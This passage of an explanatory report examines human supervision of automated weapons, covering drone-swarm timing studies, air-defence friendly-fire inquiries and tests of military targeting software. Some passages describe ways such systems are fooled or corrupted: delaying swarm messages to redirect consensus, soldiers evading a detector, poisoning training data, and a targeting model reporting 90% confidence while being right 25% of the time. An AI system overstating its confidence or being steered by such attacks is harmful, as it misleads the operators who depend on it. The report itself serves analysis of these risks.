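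Some limits can fail. The Melbourne aircraft had a geofence, a boundary set by satellite-navigation coordinates. Any aircraft that crossed it was supposed to turn back automatically, and to switch off its motors if it stayed outside. At least 11 aircraft crossed the boundary in the wind. A geofence also depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy who jams the radio link may jam too. A time limit is more reliable because the drone needs only a clock.

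Even limits that work perfectly cannot prevent a mistake that stays within them. Suppose a commander allows a group to attack armoured vehicles in a box 2 kilometres wide for 10 minutes. A car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses the box in less than two and a half minutes, so any vehicle still driving through it at the end of the attack probably entered after the attack began, without the commander knowing about it. Restricting the targets to armoured vehicles does not protect an ambulance that the software mistakes for one. The limits also still permit the attack if a ceasefire begins or friendly troops move into the box after launch.

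Shorter times and smaller boxes reduce these risks, but they also make the group less likely to find its targets. A commander who expects jamming has reason to accept that trade-off, because it may be impossible to correct the plan later.

### Orders that come too early

A swarm that is still adjusting to its last command may do better if the operator waits for it to settle before giving another. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula assumes the opposite, that a vehicle does worse the longer its operator neglects it. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, where repeated orders to join together could scatter it further.

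In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated ground robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together. The operator could tell the robots to stop, to move in a particular direction or to keep a suitable distance from one another.

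Each robot misread the ordered direction by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds to correct the error. If every robot could sense all the others, one round of averaging would be enough for them to agree, but a spread-out swarm needed several. A new order brought back the errors, and the robots had to repeat the averaging.

Everyone did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

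| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means the swarm holds together better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of an order gave about a third fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence, the idea that a swarm can perform better if its operator waits before giving a new order. The result supports the claim that frequent orders disrupt a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting improved the mission, because people found fewer targets with the delay than without it.

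The prediction display seems to have made up for most of the delay. Participants using it did not find a significantly different number of targets than they did with no delay, though 21 people are too few to show that the two conditions are equal. Prediction was fairly easy because the robots moved at a constant half a metre per second. An attack drone that can switch targets would be harder to predict.

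Orders to change spacing can do harm if they come too early. The robots worked out their neighbours' headings by watching them move, so if they had to adjust their spacing before they had agreed on a direction, their neighbours could mistake the adjustments for changes of heading. Operators who gave the most spacing orders had swarms that held together better but strayed further from the intended direction. However, the operators chose when to give these orders, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

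Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues later proved, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), that neglect benevolence occurs in a class of linear systems, a simple kind of mathematical model. They also provided an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found, in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), that people can learn to come close to that moment. Displays that show how close the swarm is to agreement can help them. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) proposes that an operator without such a display could use the time since the last order as a rough guide, along with how well the swarm is keeping together and on course.

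An enemy might exploit the same sensitivity to timing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, Nagavalli's doctoral thesis showed that changing only the timing of some members' information updates can change what the whole swarm agrees on. An enemy who delayed a few drones' messages might therefore redirect the group without forging any orders.

Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require time-critical decisions, including many military tasks. She also cites researchers who think it could be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm behaves dangerously. She is mainly concerned with swarms whose behaviour emerges from many local interactions, but the groups of three to eight drones used in Ukraine are much simpler.

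The experiment measured the effects of changing direction and spacing, not of an emergency halt. The stop command in Walker and colleagues' simulation switched off the robots' motors, which requires no agreement between them. Aircraft still have to avoid one another while they break off, but a simple halt should be less sensitive to timing than an order to regroup or attack somewhere else, so an operator who sees a drone turning towards an ambulance gains little by waiting for the rest of the group to settle.

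## What happened when weapon operators had only seconds to intervene?

Nobody seems to have published a timed record of an operator stopping a group of attack drones, but air-defence crews have supervised fast automated weapons for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and catalogues the automated features of 28 such systems. When these weapons have shot down the wrong aircraft, official inquiries have sometimes reconstructed the event to the second.

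### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile, has two modes. Hawley (2017), who has more than 35 years of experience with the system, mostly as an engineering psychologist, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In both modes, the radar detects an object and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can abort the interceptor in flight in either mode.

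Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and classification mistakes are more likely. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement without switching the automation off.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can leave the decision to fire to a person or automatically engage anything that matches rules the commander has set for the mission. Crews have less control over Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Once they have switched it to automatic, it finds a target, fires and corrects its aim, and they can only order it to stop.

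How long a crew has depends on how far away the radar can see the threat. The curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves until it is quite close. The distance at which it appears is roughly

*distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 27.5 kilometres. Suppose the ship's interceptors average 900 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres away, while the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres.

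| Speed of the incoming missile | Time from horizon to impact | Time left to launch an interceptor | Time from gun range to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 69 s | 7 s |
| 900 m/s | 31 s | 19 s | 2 s |

The drone operator in the earlier example needed 7.5 seconds to decide. A person that quick could approve an interceptor launch in either row, but could not approve the Phalanx gun's fire in time. The operator therefore has to decide whether to switch Phalanx to automatic before anyone knows what it will shoot at. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack. The battleship USS Missouri had released chaff, metal strips used as a decoy. The Jarrett's gun locked onto the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

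### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner almost immediately. A crew member picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew came to believe an F-14 fighter was approaching.

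According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship broadcast warnings and received no answer. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but others called out that it was descending towards the ship. Two missiles hit the Airbus about seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board.

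The data that Aegis recorded showed that the aircraft had been climbing the whole time. Steven Wills, a former naval officer, told Texas Public Radio's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". In this case the data were correct but hard to use, because the large screens did not show altitude. The crew had to read it from a small numerical display and work out for themselves whether it was rising. The inquiry attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

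### The two Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

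The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

The Army responded by inserting a pause. Batteries remained in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. As Hawley tells it, the next shooting, on 2 April, happened because of this arrangement:

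1. Electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor, which steers itself in the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot.

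The standby rule had in effect put a human back in the loop, since nothing could fire until somebody changed the launchers' status. But the person who gave that approval either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias. He believes the launch crew thought they were shooting at a missile rather than an F/A-18, in which case they had no reason to abort.

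Neither accident surprised him. In a 1992 paper he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. But Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army overconfident, and it cut the experience and training of its crews.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for an American counterattack, but it did not close the airspace over Tehran. A few hours later, an Iranian crew operating a Tor short-range air-defence missile system shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

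According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, a missile crew had moved their vehicle without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target over the radio more than 20 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. He fired about 20 seconds later, without an answer or permission. A second missile followed roughly half a minute after the first.

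Days after the event, an Iranian general said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. By the report's timings, the operator fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, though the general may have meant only the last part of that interval. The misalignment explains only the wrong direction. It would not have changed the target's measured height, and the target was climbing steadily, which would be odd for a cruise missile on its way to attack Tehran. The report is also Iran's account of its own forces, and outsiders could not check much of it.

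### The F/A-18 over the Red Sea

In the best-documented recent case, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman on the night of 21 December 2024 (22 December local time). The Navy published its investigation a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the shooting. Times below are in GMT.

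| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes against the Houthis in Yemen |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, is down |
| Later that evening | The Gettysburg's crew believe that all friendly aircraft have landed, and two F/A-18s get the label "unknown" |
| 11:25–11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of them |
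| 11:25 to almost 11:30 p.m. | The officer in charge of the watch gives no order to cancel an engagement or cease fire |

The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew had one hand on the ejection handle as they tried to outrun the missile fired at them, which passed one or two plane lengths behind. Seck also quotes a radio call, "Stop shooting at us", made after the first report that the ship was engaging a target.

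TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a fuller list of causes. The IFF equipment was faulty, which the people on duty did not know. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The cruiser, which was in charge of the group's air defence, had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the other ships. Some calls to cease fire were not heard or were ignored. Officials traced part of the IFF problem to software that also affected other Aegis ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

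Even so, the investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. Both missiles launched within about a minute, so only a very quick order to cease fire could have prevented the second launch. To prevent the first, somebody would have had to notice earlier that the targets were jets, not missiles.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The 2026 war with Iran has produced one acknowledged friendly-fire case, but it is a poor test of automated weapons. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in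 Air & Space Forces Magazine, later cited unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

If a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three F-15Es, a pilot made the mistake, possibly at close range. A video shows the F/A-18 and an F-15E near each other, and a former F/A-18 pilot said in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* that he had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make that mistake. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). No investigator has published an explanation.

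### Would more time have helped?

In the cases with published timings, people had between 45 seconds and nearly 4 minutes, far more than the 7 or 8 seconds that drivers needed to understand a traffic scene. A lack of time therefore cannot fully explain why they fired.

| Case | Time to decide | Error in the equipment or its data | Error by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 3 min 40 s | Track correct, but altitude hard to read | Took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
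| Tornado | About 1 min | Jet classified as an anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Fired without waiting; poor training in false alarms |
| F/A-18 (2003) | No published figure | Track of a missile that did not exist | Did not foresee that "ready" meant "fire" |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | Bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees | Failed to realign the system; fired without permission |
| F/A-18 (2024) | No published figure | Faulty IFF and data link | Lost track of friendly aircraft; missed calls to cease fire |

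Extra time helps only if it brings new information. The Tornado crew would probably have benefited from another half minute, because the aircraft was about to change course, which would have changed its classification. The Tor operator was waiting for a reply to a message that had not arrived, so he might never have received one, although the Boeing's continued climb might have given him useful information. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude available throughout, but needed a display that showed at a glance whether it was rising.

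Better classification would not have been enough either. It would have saved the Tornado, and probably the F/A-18 in 2003, but Aegis tracked the Iranian Airbus correctly and the crew still drew the wrong conclusion. Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control, which fit these failures rather well. Operators must understand how the system works, which the tactical director apparently did not in that moment. They must understand the situation, which the Gettysburg's captain did not. They must also be able to question the machine's output, which the Patriot crews had not learned to do.

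Training can improve all three, but Bode and Watts warn that it will not fully solve the problem. They argue that automation has left operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators do little for most of a shift, then have to judge a system they rarely operate. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study of the 2003 shootings, described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The Army has since taught Patriot crews to query the system's classifications and added checks before it fires. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

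### The shootings that did not happen

It is hard to find a well-documented case of an operator cancelling a wrong engagement in its last seconds. The Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 and did not fire, but the reason is not given in public accounts. The captain of the Sides judged the Airbus correctly, but he was not the one about to shoot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 but does not say how they ended. Some friendly aircraft have survived by luck, as in February 2024, when the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea and both malfunctioned.

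Successful interventions are probably more common than this. A mistaken shot leaves a wreck and often leads to an inquiry with legal powers and a published report. A crew that holds fire may never learn that the blip was friendly. If they do learn it, reporting the event means admitting that they nearly shot down a colleague, and details of how the system misclassified the aircraft are likely to be secret. A US official told CNN that near-fratricides "have been common" in the Strait of Hormuz during the current war, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. The official said this only after an F-16 was lost on 4 December 2026, when investigators were considering friendly fire among other possible causes.

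The accident inquiries are good evidence of how human supervision fails, but they provide almost no evidence of how often. If crews caught 19 of every 20 wrong engagements, the public record would still consist mainly of the ones they missed. Armed forces could estimate how often supervision fails by logging every engagement that a person refused or aborted and later checking what the target was.

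### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automated air defence can point to attacks that no crew could handle by hand. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 7.5 seconds for each, the operator can approve 8 interceptions and the other 12 missiles get no response. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that a saturation attack with ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He also thinks that operators who trust the system too little can do harm by holding it back.

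CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an Army report, obtained by CBS, on the opening hours of the 2026 war. The report calls Iran's bombardment the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of it, but a drone that nobody detected killed six soldiers in Kuwait the day before Kuwaiti forces shot down the F-15Es. The report shows how much depends on air defence, but it does not separate the interceptions that people approved from those they left to the machines, so it cannot be used to work out how many lives automatic fire saved.

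This argument supports automatic fire during a mass attack, but the Patriot batteries of 2003 faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the batteries were likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually, even if classification errors were very rare. After the second shooting, the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the batteries from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came after the change.

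A sensible commander would switch modes as the threat changes, but to do that, someone has to recognise the start of a mass attack and remember which mode each battery is in.

### From batteries to moving groups

Several of these failures could recur almost unchanged in groups of armed drones. An order to move closer or prepare could trigger an attack, as "ready" did in 2003, if the operator has forgotten which mode the vehicles are in. A drone that loses its intended target could lock onto something else nearby, as the Patriot interceptor did. The Gettysburg's trouble with Link 16 and IFF matters even more for drones that divide targets among themselves, because these drones depend on the same kind of shared data.

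Drone operators would also lack some of the advantages that air-defence crews had. Aegis has a control room full of specialists, any of whom can object, while a group of drones may have only one operator. A battery stays in place with its operators close by, whereas an order to hold fire might have to reach a dozen moving drones through jamming. Air-defence radar also has a simpler task, because it sorts a limited number of fast objects into a few classes, while a drone over a town has to distinguish vehicles, people and wreckage at close quarters.

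The software is different too. ARI points out that systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace a bad decision afterwards, as they did with the false missile track. A system that has learned to recognise targets from examples has no such rules to inspect, so investigators may not be able to tell why it targeted an ambulance, for example.

Supervising attack drones is easier in one respect, though, because the decision can usually wait. A drone sent to attack a parked truck can usually delay its strike, but an air-defence crew who hold fire against a real missile may die in the next minute. That is why the minute available in the Tornado case felt so short to the crew. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for human decisions reflects this difference by exempting time-critical defensive systems. The exemption makes sense for Phalanx but makes little sense for an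 attack drone, unless its designers have given it so little fuel, or so short a final approach, that it cannot wait.

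## Do machines make fewer battlefield errors than people?

Slow human supervision would matter less if autonomous weapons seldom made mistakes, or at least made fewer than the people they replace. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that they could make fewer, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it has identified a target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It doesn't become frightened, angry or tired. It also need not share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin thinks is partly why the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner.

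Arkin's evidence on anger includes a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. However, Arkin is writing about what robots might one day manage in narrow situations, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until they can.

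In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the US government argued more broadly that autonomy could protect civilians. It said, for example, that munitions could deactivate themselves, commanders could get better estimates of a strike's effects, and troops would have less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

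Senior officers now tend to promise speed and capacity rather than fewer errors. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do" in April 2026, but Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) does not report him saying that they make fewer mistakes. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose for *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that he favours AI in target selection because it can get through far more data than his analysts could. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs Air Force experiments with planning software, is an exception because he says the software improves the quality of plans as well as the speed of planning.

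Ohlund's claim is about planning, not about recognising or hitting targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Praise often doesn't carry over either, since software that plans an air raid well may still be unable to tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

### Planning an attack

The best measurements come from three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the US Air Force ran in 2025. Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the resulting plans with those that military staff made by their usual methods. A plan might specify which aircraft should attack which targets, and with which weapons.

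| Experiment | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with accuracy "on par" |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% of plans valid for the best tool |

Some of the software's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The Pentagon nevertheless says the software is as accurate as people. Both claims can be true if the people also made many mistakes.

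The department adds that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. This is an advantage of software, because a single correction removes the mistake from every later plan. The size of the improvement also means that one fault had made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 plans are valid, 1,800 are flawed. A commander would carry out only one plan per problem, so most of the flawed ones would do no harm. But a person who couldn't spot subtle errors and picked at random would choose a flawed plan for about 6 of the 20 problems. The experiment didn't test software working alone; it compared human-only teams with teams of people using software, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,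 Despite Hallucinations*.

The most striking figures come from DASH-3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley from an Air Force public-affairs office, reports that people made invalid plans 52% of the time and the best software 3% of the time. However, the comparison overstates the software's advantage in several ways.

Seven teams took part, and the 97% figure is for the best tool. Henley gives no figures for the other six. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the company behind that tool had put all the data into a standard form and translated the written briefing for its software. The human planners had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks they knew. One planner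 was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

The organisers deliberately put participants under stress, so DASH-3 is a partial test of Arkin's argument. When people had to decide quickly, they forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This is decent evidence that software can keep working under pressure that makes people perform worse, although the pressure came from too much information and too little time rather than from enemy fire.

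None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. Still, software probably already makes fewer planning errors than hurried staff, if someone has prepared the data well. The task in DASH-2 was to plan strikes on a given set of targets. A tactically valid plan can still send a missile to a school if the target list describes the school as a barracks.

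### Hitting the chosen target

Software can also help a weapon reach the target a person has chosen. In many newer Ukrainian attack drones, the pilot marks a target in the video and the software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so the attack can continue when jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

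These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and units with the newest drones may also have the best pilots. But the difference is large and has an obvious cause, since a pilot who loses the video can't steer.

At the midpoints of the two ranges, hit rates of 15% and 75%, an attacker needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit without the software (1 ÷ 0.15) and 1.3 with it (1 ÷ 0.75). Misses per hit therefore fall from 5.7 to 0.3. Each miss is an armed drone that comes down somewhere nobody chose, so better steering should reduce accidental damage.

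If the pilot has mistaken an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, a drone with a 15% hit rate will probably miss it, while one with a 75% hit rate will probably destroy it. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the harm from bad aim but increases the harm from choosing the wrong target.

### Recognising the target

A group of drones that chooses its own targets has to recognise them, and the evidence for software is weakest on this task. Much of the public record comes from the early years of Maven, which first used software to find people and objects in drone video. UAS Vision reported that during trials in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates.

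Special-operations troops had a worse experience with Maven. Its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. During one live raid, however, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

Software can classify 95% of vehicles correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts if few of the vehicles are military. Suppose it watches 1,000 vehicles pass along a road, of which 20 are military, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles but also 49 of the 980 civilian ones, so 49 of its 68 alerts, or 72%, are wrong. A person with the same accuracy would have the same problem. An analyst with time to check can discard the false alarms, but a weapon that attacks whatever it flags would attack all 49 civilian vehicles.

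ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automation improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but offers no measurement to support this. A proper test would show trained observers and software the same military vehicles in sun, snow, rain and smoke, but few results from such tests are public.

Laboratory research on ordinary photographs is the nearest substitute for battlefield data. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on photographs they had blurred, faded or covered in visual noise. People did better with nearly every kind of distortion. Networks trained on one kind outperformed people on it but remained very poor at the others.

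Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues found that the best newer networks outdid people on most such tests, so software need not be worse than people in bad conditions. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which makes the result weak evidence about observers who can keep looking. The networks still made different mistakes from people, which suggests that each could catch some of the other's errors.

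### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Critics object that good test results may not carry over to the next battlefield. Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and its performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from them. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Maven had difficulty with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

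A change of camera can do the same. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was right only about 25% of the time on the new data. As the title suggests, its own estimate was 90%. A supervisor who sees "90% confident" on the screen and has a few seconds to decide has little reason to object.

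Both examples are several years old, and engineers now have better models, but they cannot always run them on a drone. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Extra sensors help, but small expendable drones lack the spare carrying capacity and power for them. He also points out that Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry bulky sensors and drive on approved roads, still need guidance from remote workers in difficult situations.

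Engineers can retrain a model once they know it is failing. The improvement in Maven's first trials took days, less time than most armies would need to retrain their observers. But according to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm can take as many as 10,000 accurately labelled images. The group will keep making the same mistake until someone has noticed it, collected the images and updated every drone.

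An enemy can also deliberately create unfamiliar conditions. In an American test that Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), engineers spent days training a detection system on marines walking around, then challenged eight marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, though a human sentry would presumably have noticed the box.

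Decoys such as inflatable tanks fool people too, but soldiers differ in what fools them. Drones that run the same model share its weaknesses, so a paint pattern that makes one drone misread a vehicle works on all of them. ARI also warns of data poisoning, in which an opponent corrupts the examples the software learns from, so the weapon is already flawed when it arrives.

### Error rates and numbers of errors

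Even if software makes mistakes less often than people, an army that uses it may make more mistakes in total. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target 5% of the time and carry out 20 attacks a day, which produces one error on average. If autonomous weapons attack the wrong target only 2% of the time but let the army carry out 200 attacks a day, they produce four errors on average. In this example, the total falls only if the army carries out fewer than 50 attacks a day with the new weapons.

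Whether four errors are worse than one depends on what the extra attacks achieve. The lower error rate is a clear gain if the extra attacks end the war sooner, or if the army would have made all 200 attacks anyway with less accurate weapons, but not if they hit targets that weren't worth hitting before attacks became easy. The American campaign in Iran suggests how quickly the number of attacks can grow. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited AI with helping to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. An error rate of 2% would mean 40 wrong targets in those four days.

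Weapons in a group may also make errors at the same time. Suppose that each of 20 drones has a 2% chance of picking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the only possible error is a fault that all the drones share, the chance of any error is only 2%, but all 20 drones will then pick the wrong target.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
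|---|---|---|
| No drone is wrong | 67% | 98% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 27% | 0% |
| Two or more are wrong | 6% | 2% (all 20) |
| Average number of wrong drones | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average is the same in both columns, so a test that reports only an error rate can't distinguish between them. To a supervisor, they are completely different. Suppose that the drones attack simultaneously and the operator has time to stop only one. With independent errors, the operator would prevent 83% of the wrong attacks, because there is usually only one to stop. With a shared fault, the operator would stop one in 20, or 5%. Only an order to halt the whole group would help. (It might at least be easier to notice that something is wrong when all 20 drones turn towards a hospital.)

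Cross-checking between drones has the same limitation. If three drones each misidentify vehicles 2% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If the errors come from a shared fault, all three drones make the same mistakes and the error rate stays at 2%.

Real groups fall between the two cases. Dust on one camera affects one drone, but drones that run the same model and exchange data are closer to the shared case. Human organisations can also have shared faults, particularly when many people rely on one database.

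### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. In October, officials were planning to hold back the full report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The most detailed account of the cause, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain'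 that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), therefore relies on unnamed officials involved in the investigation. Several other outlets repeat the same material, which originated with Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little. As these officials describe it, the mistake built up over years:

1. Analysts correctly recorded the site as part of a military compound.
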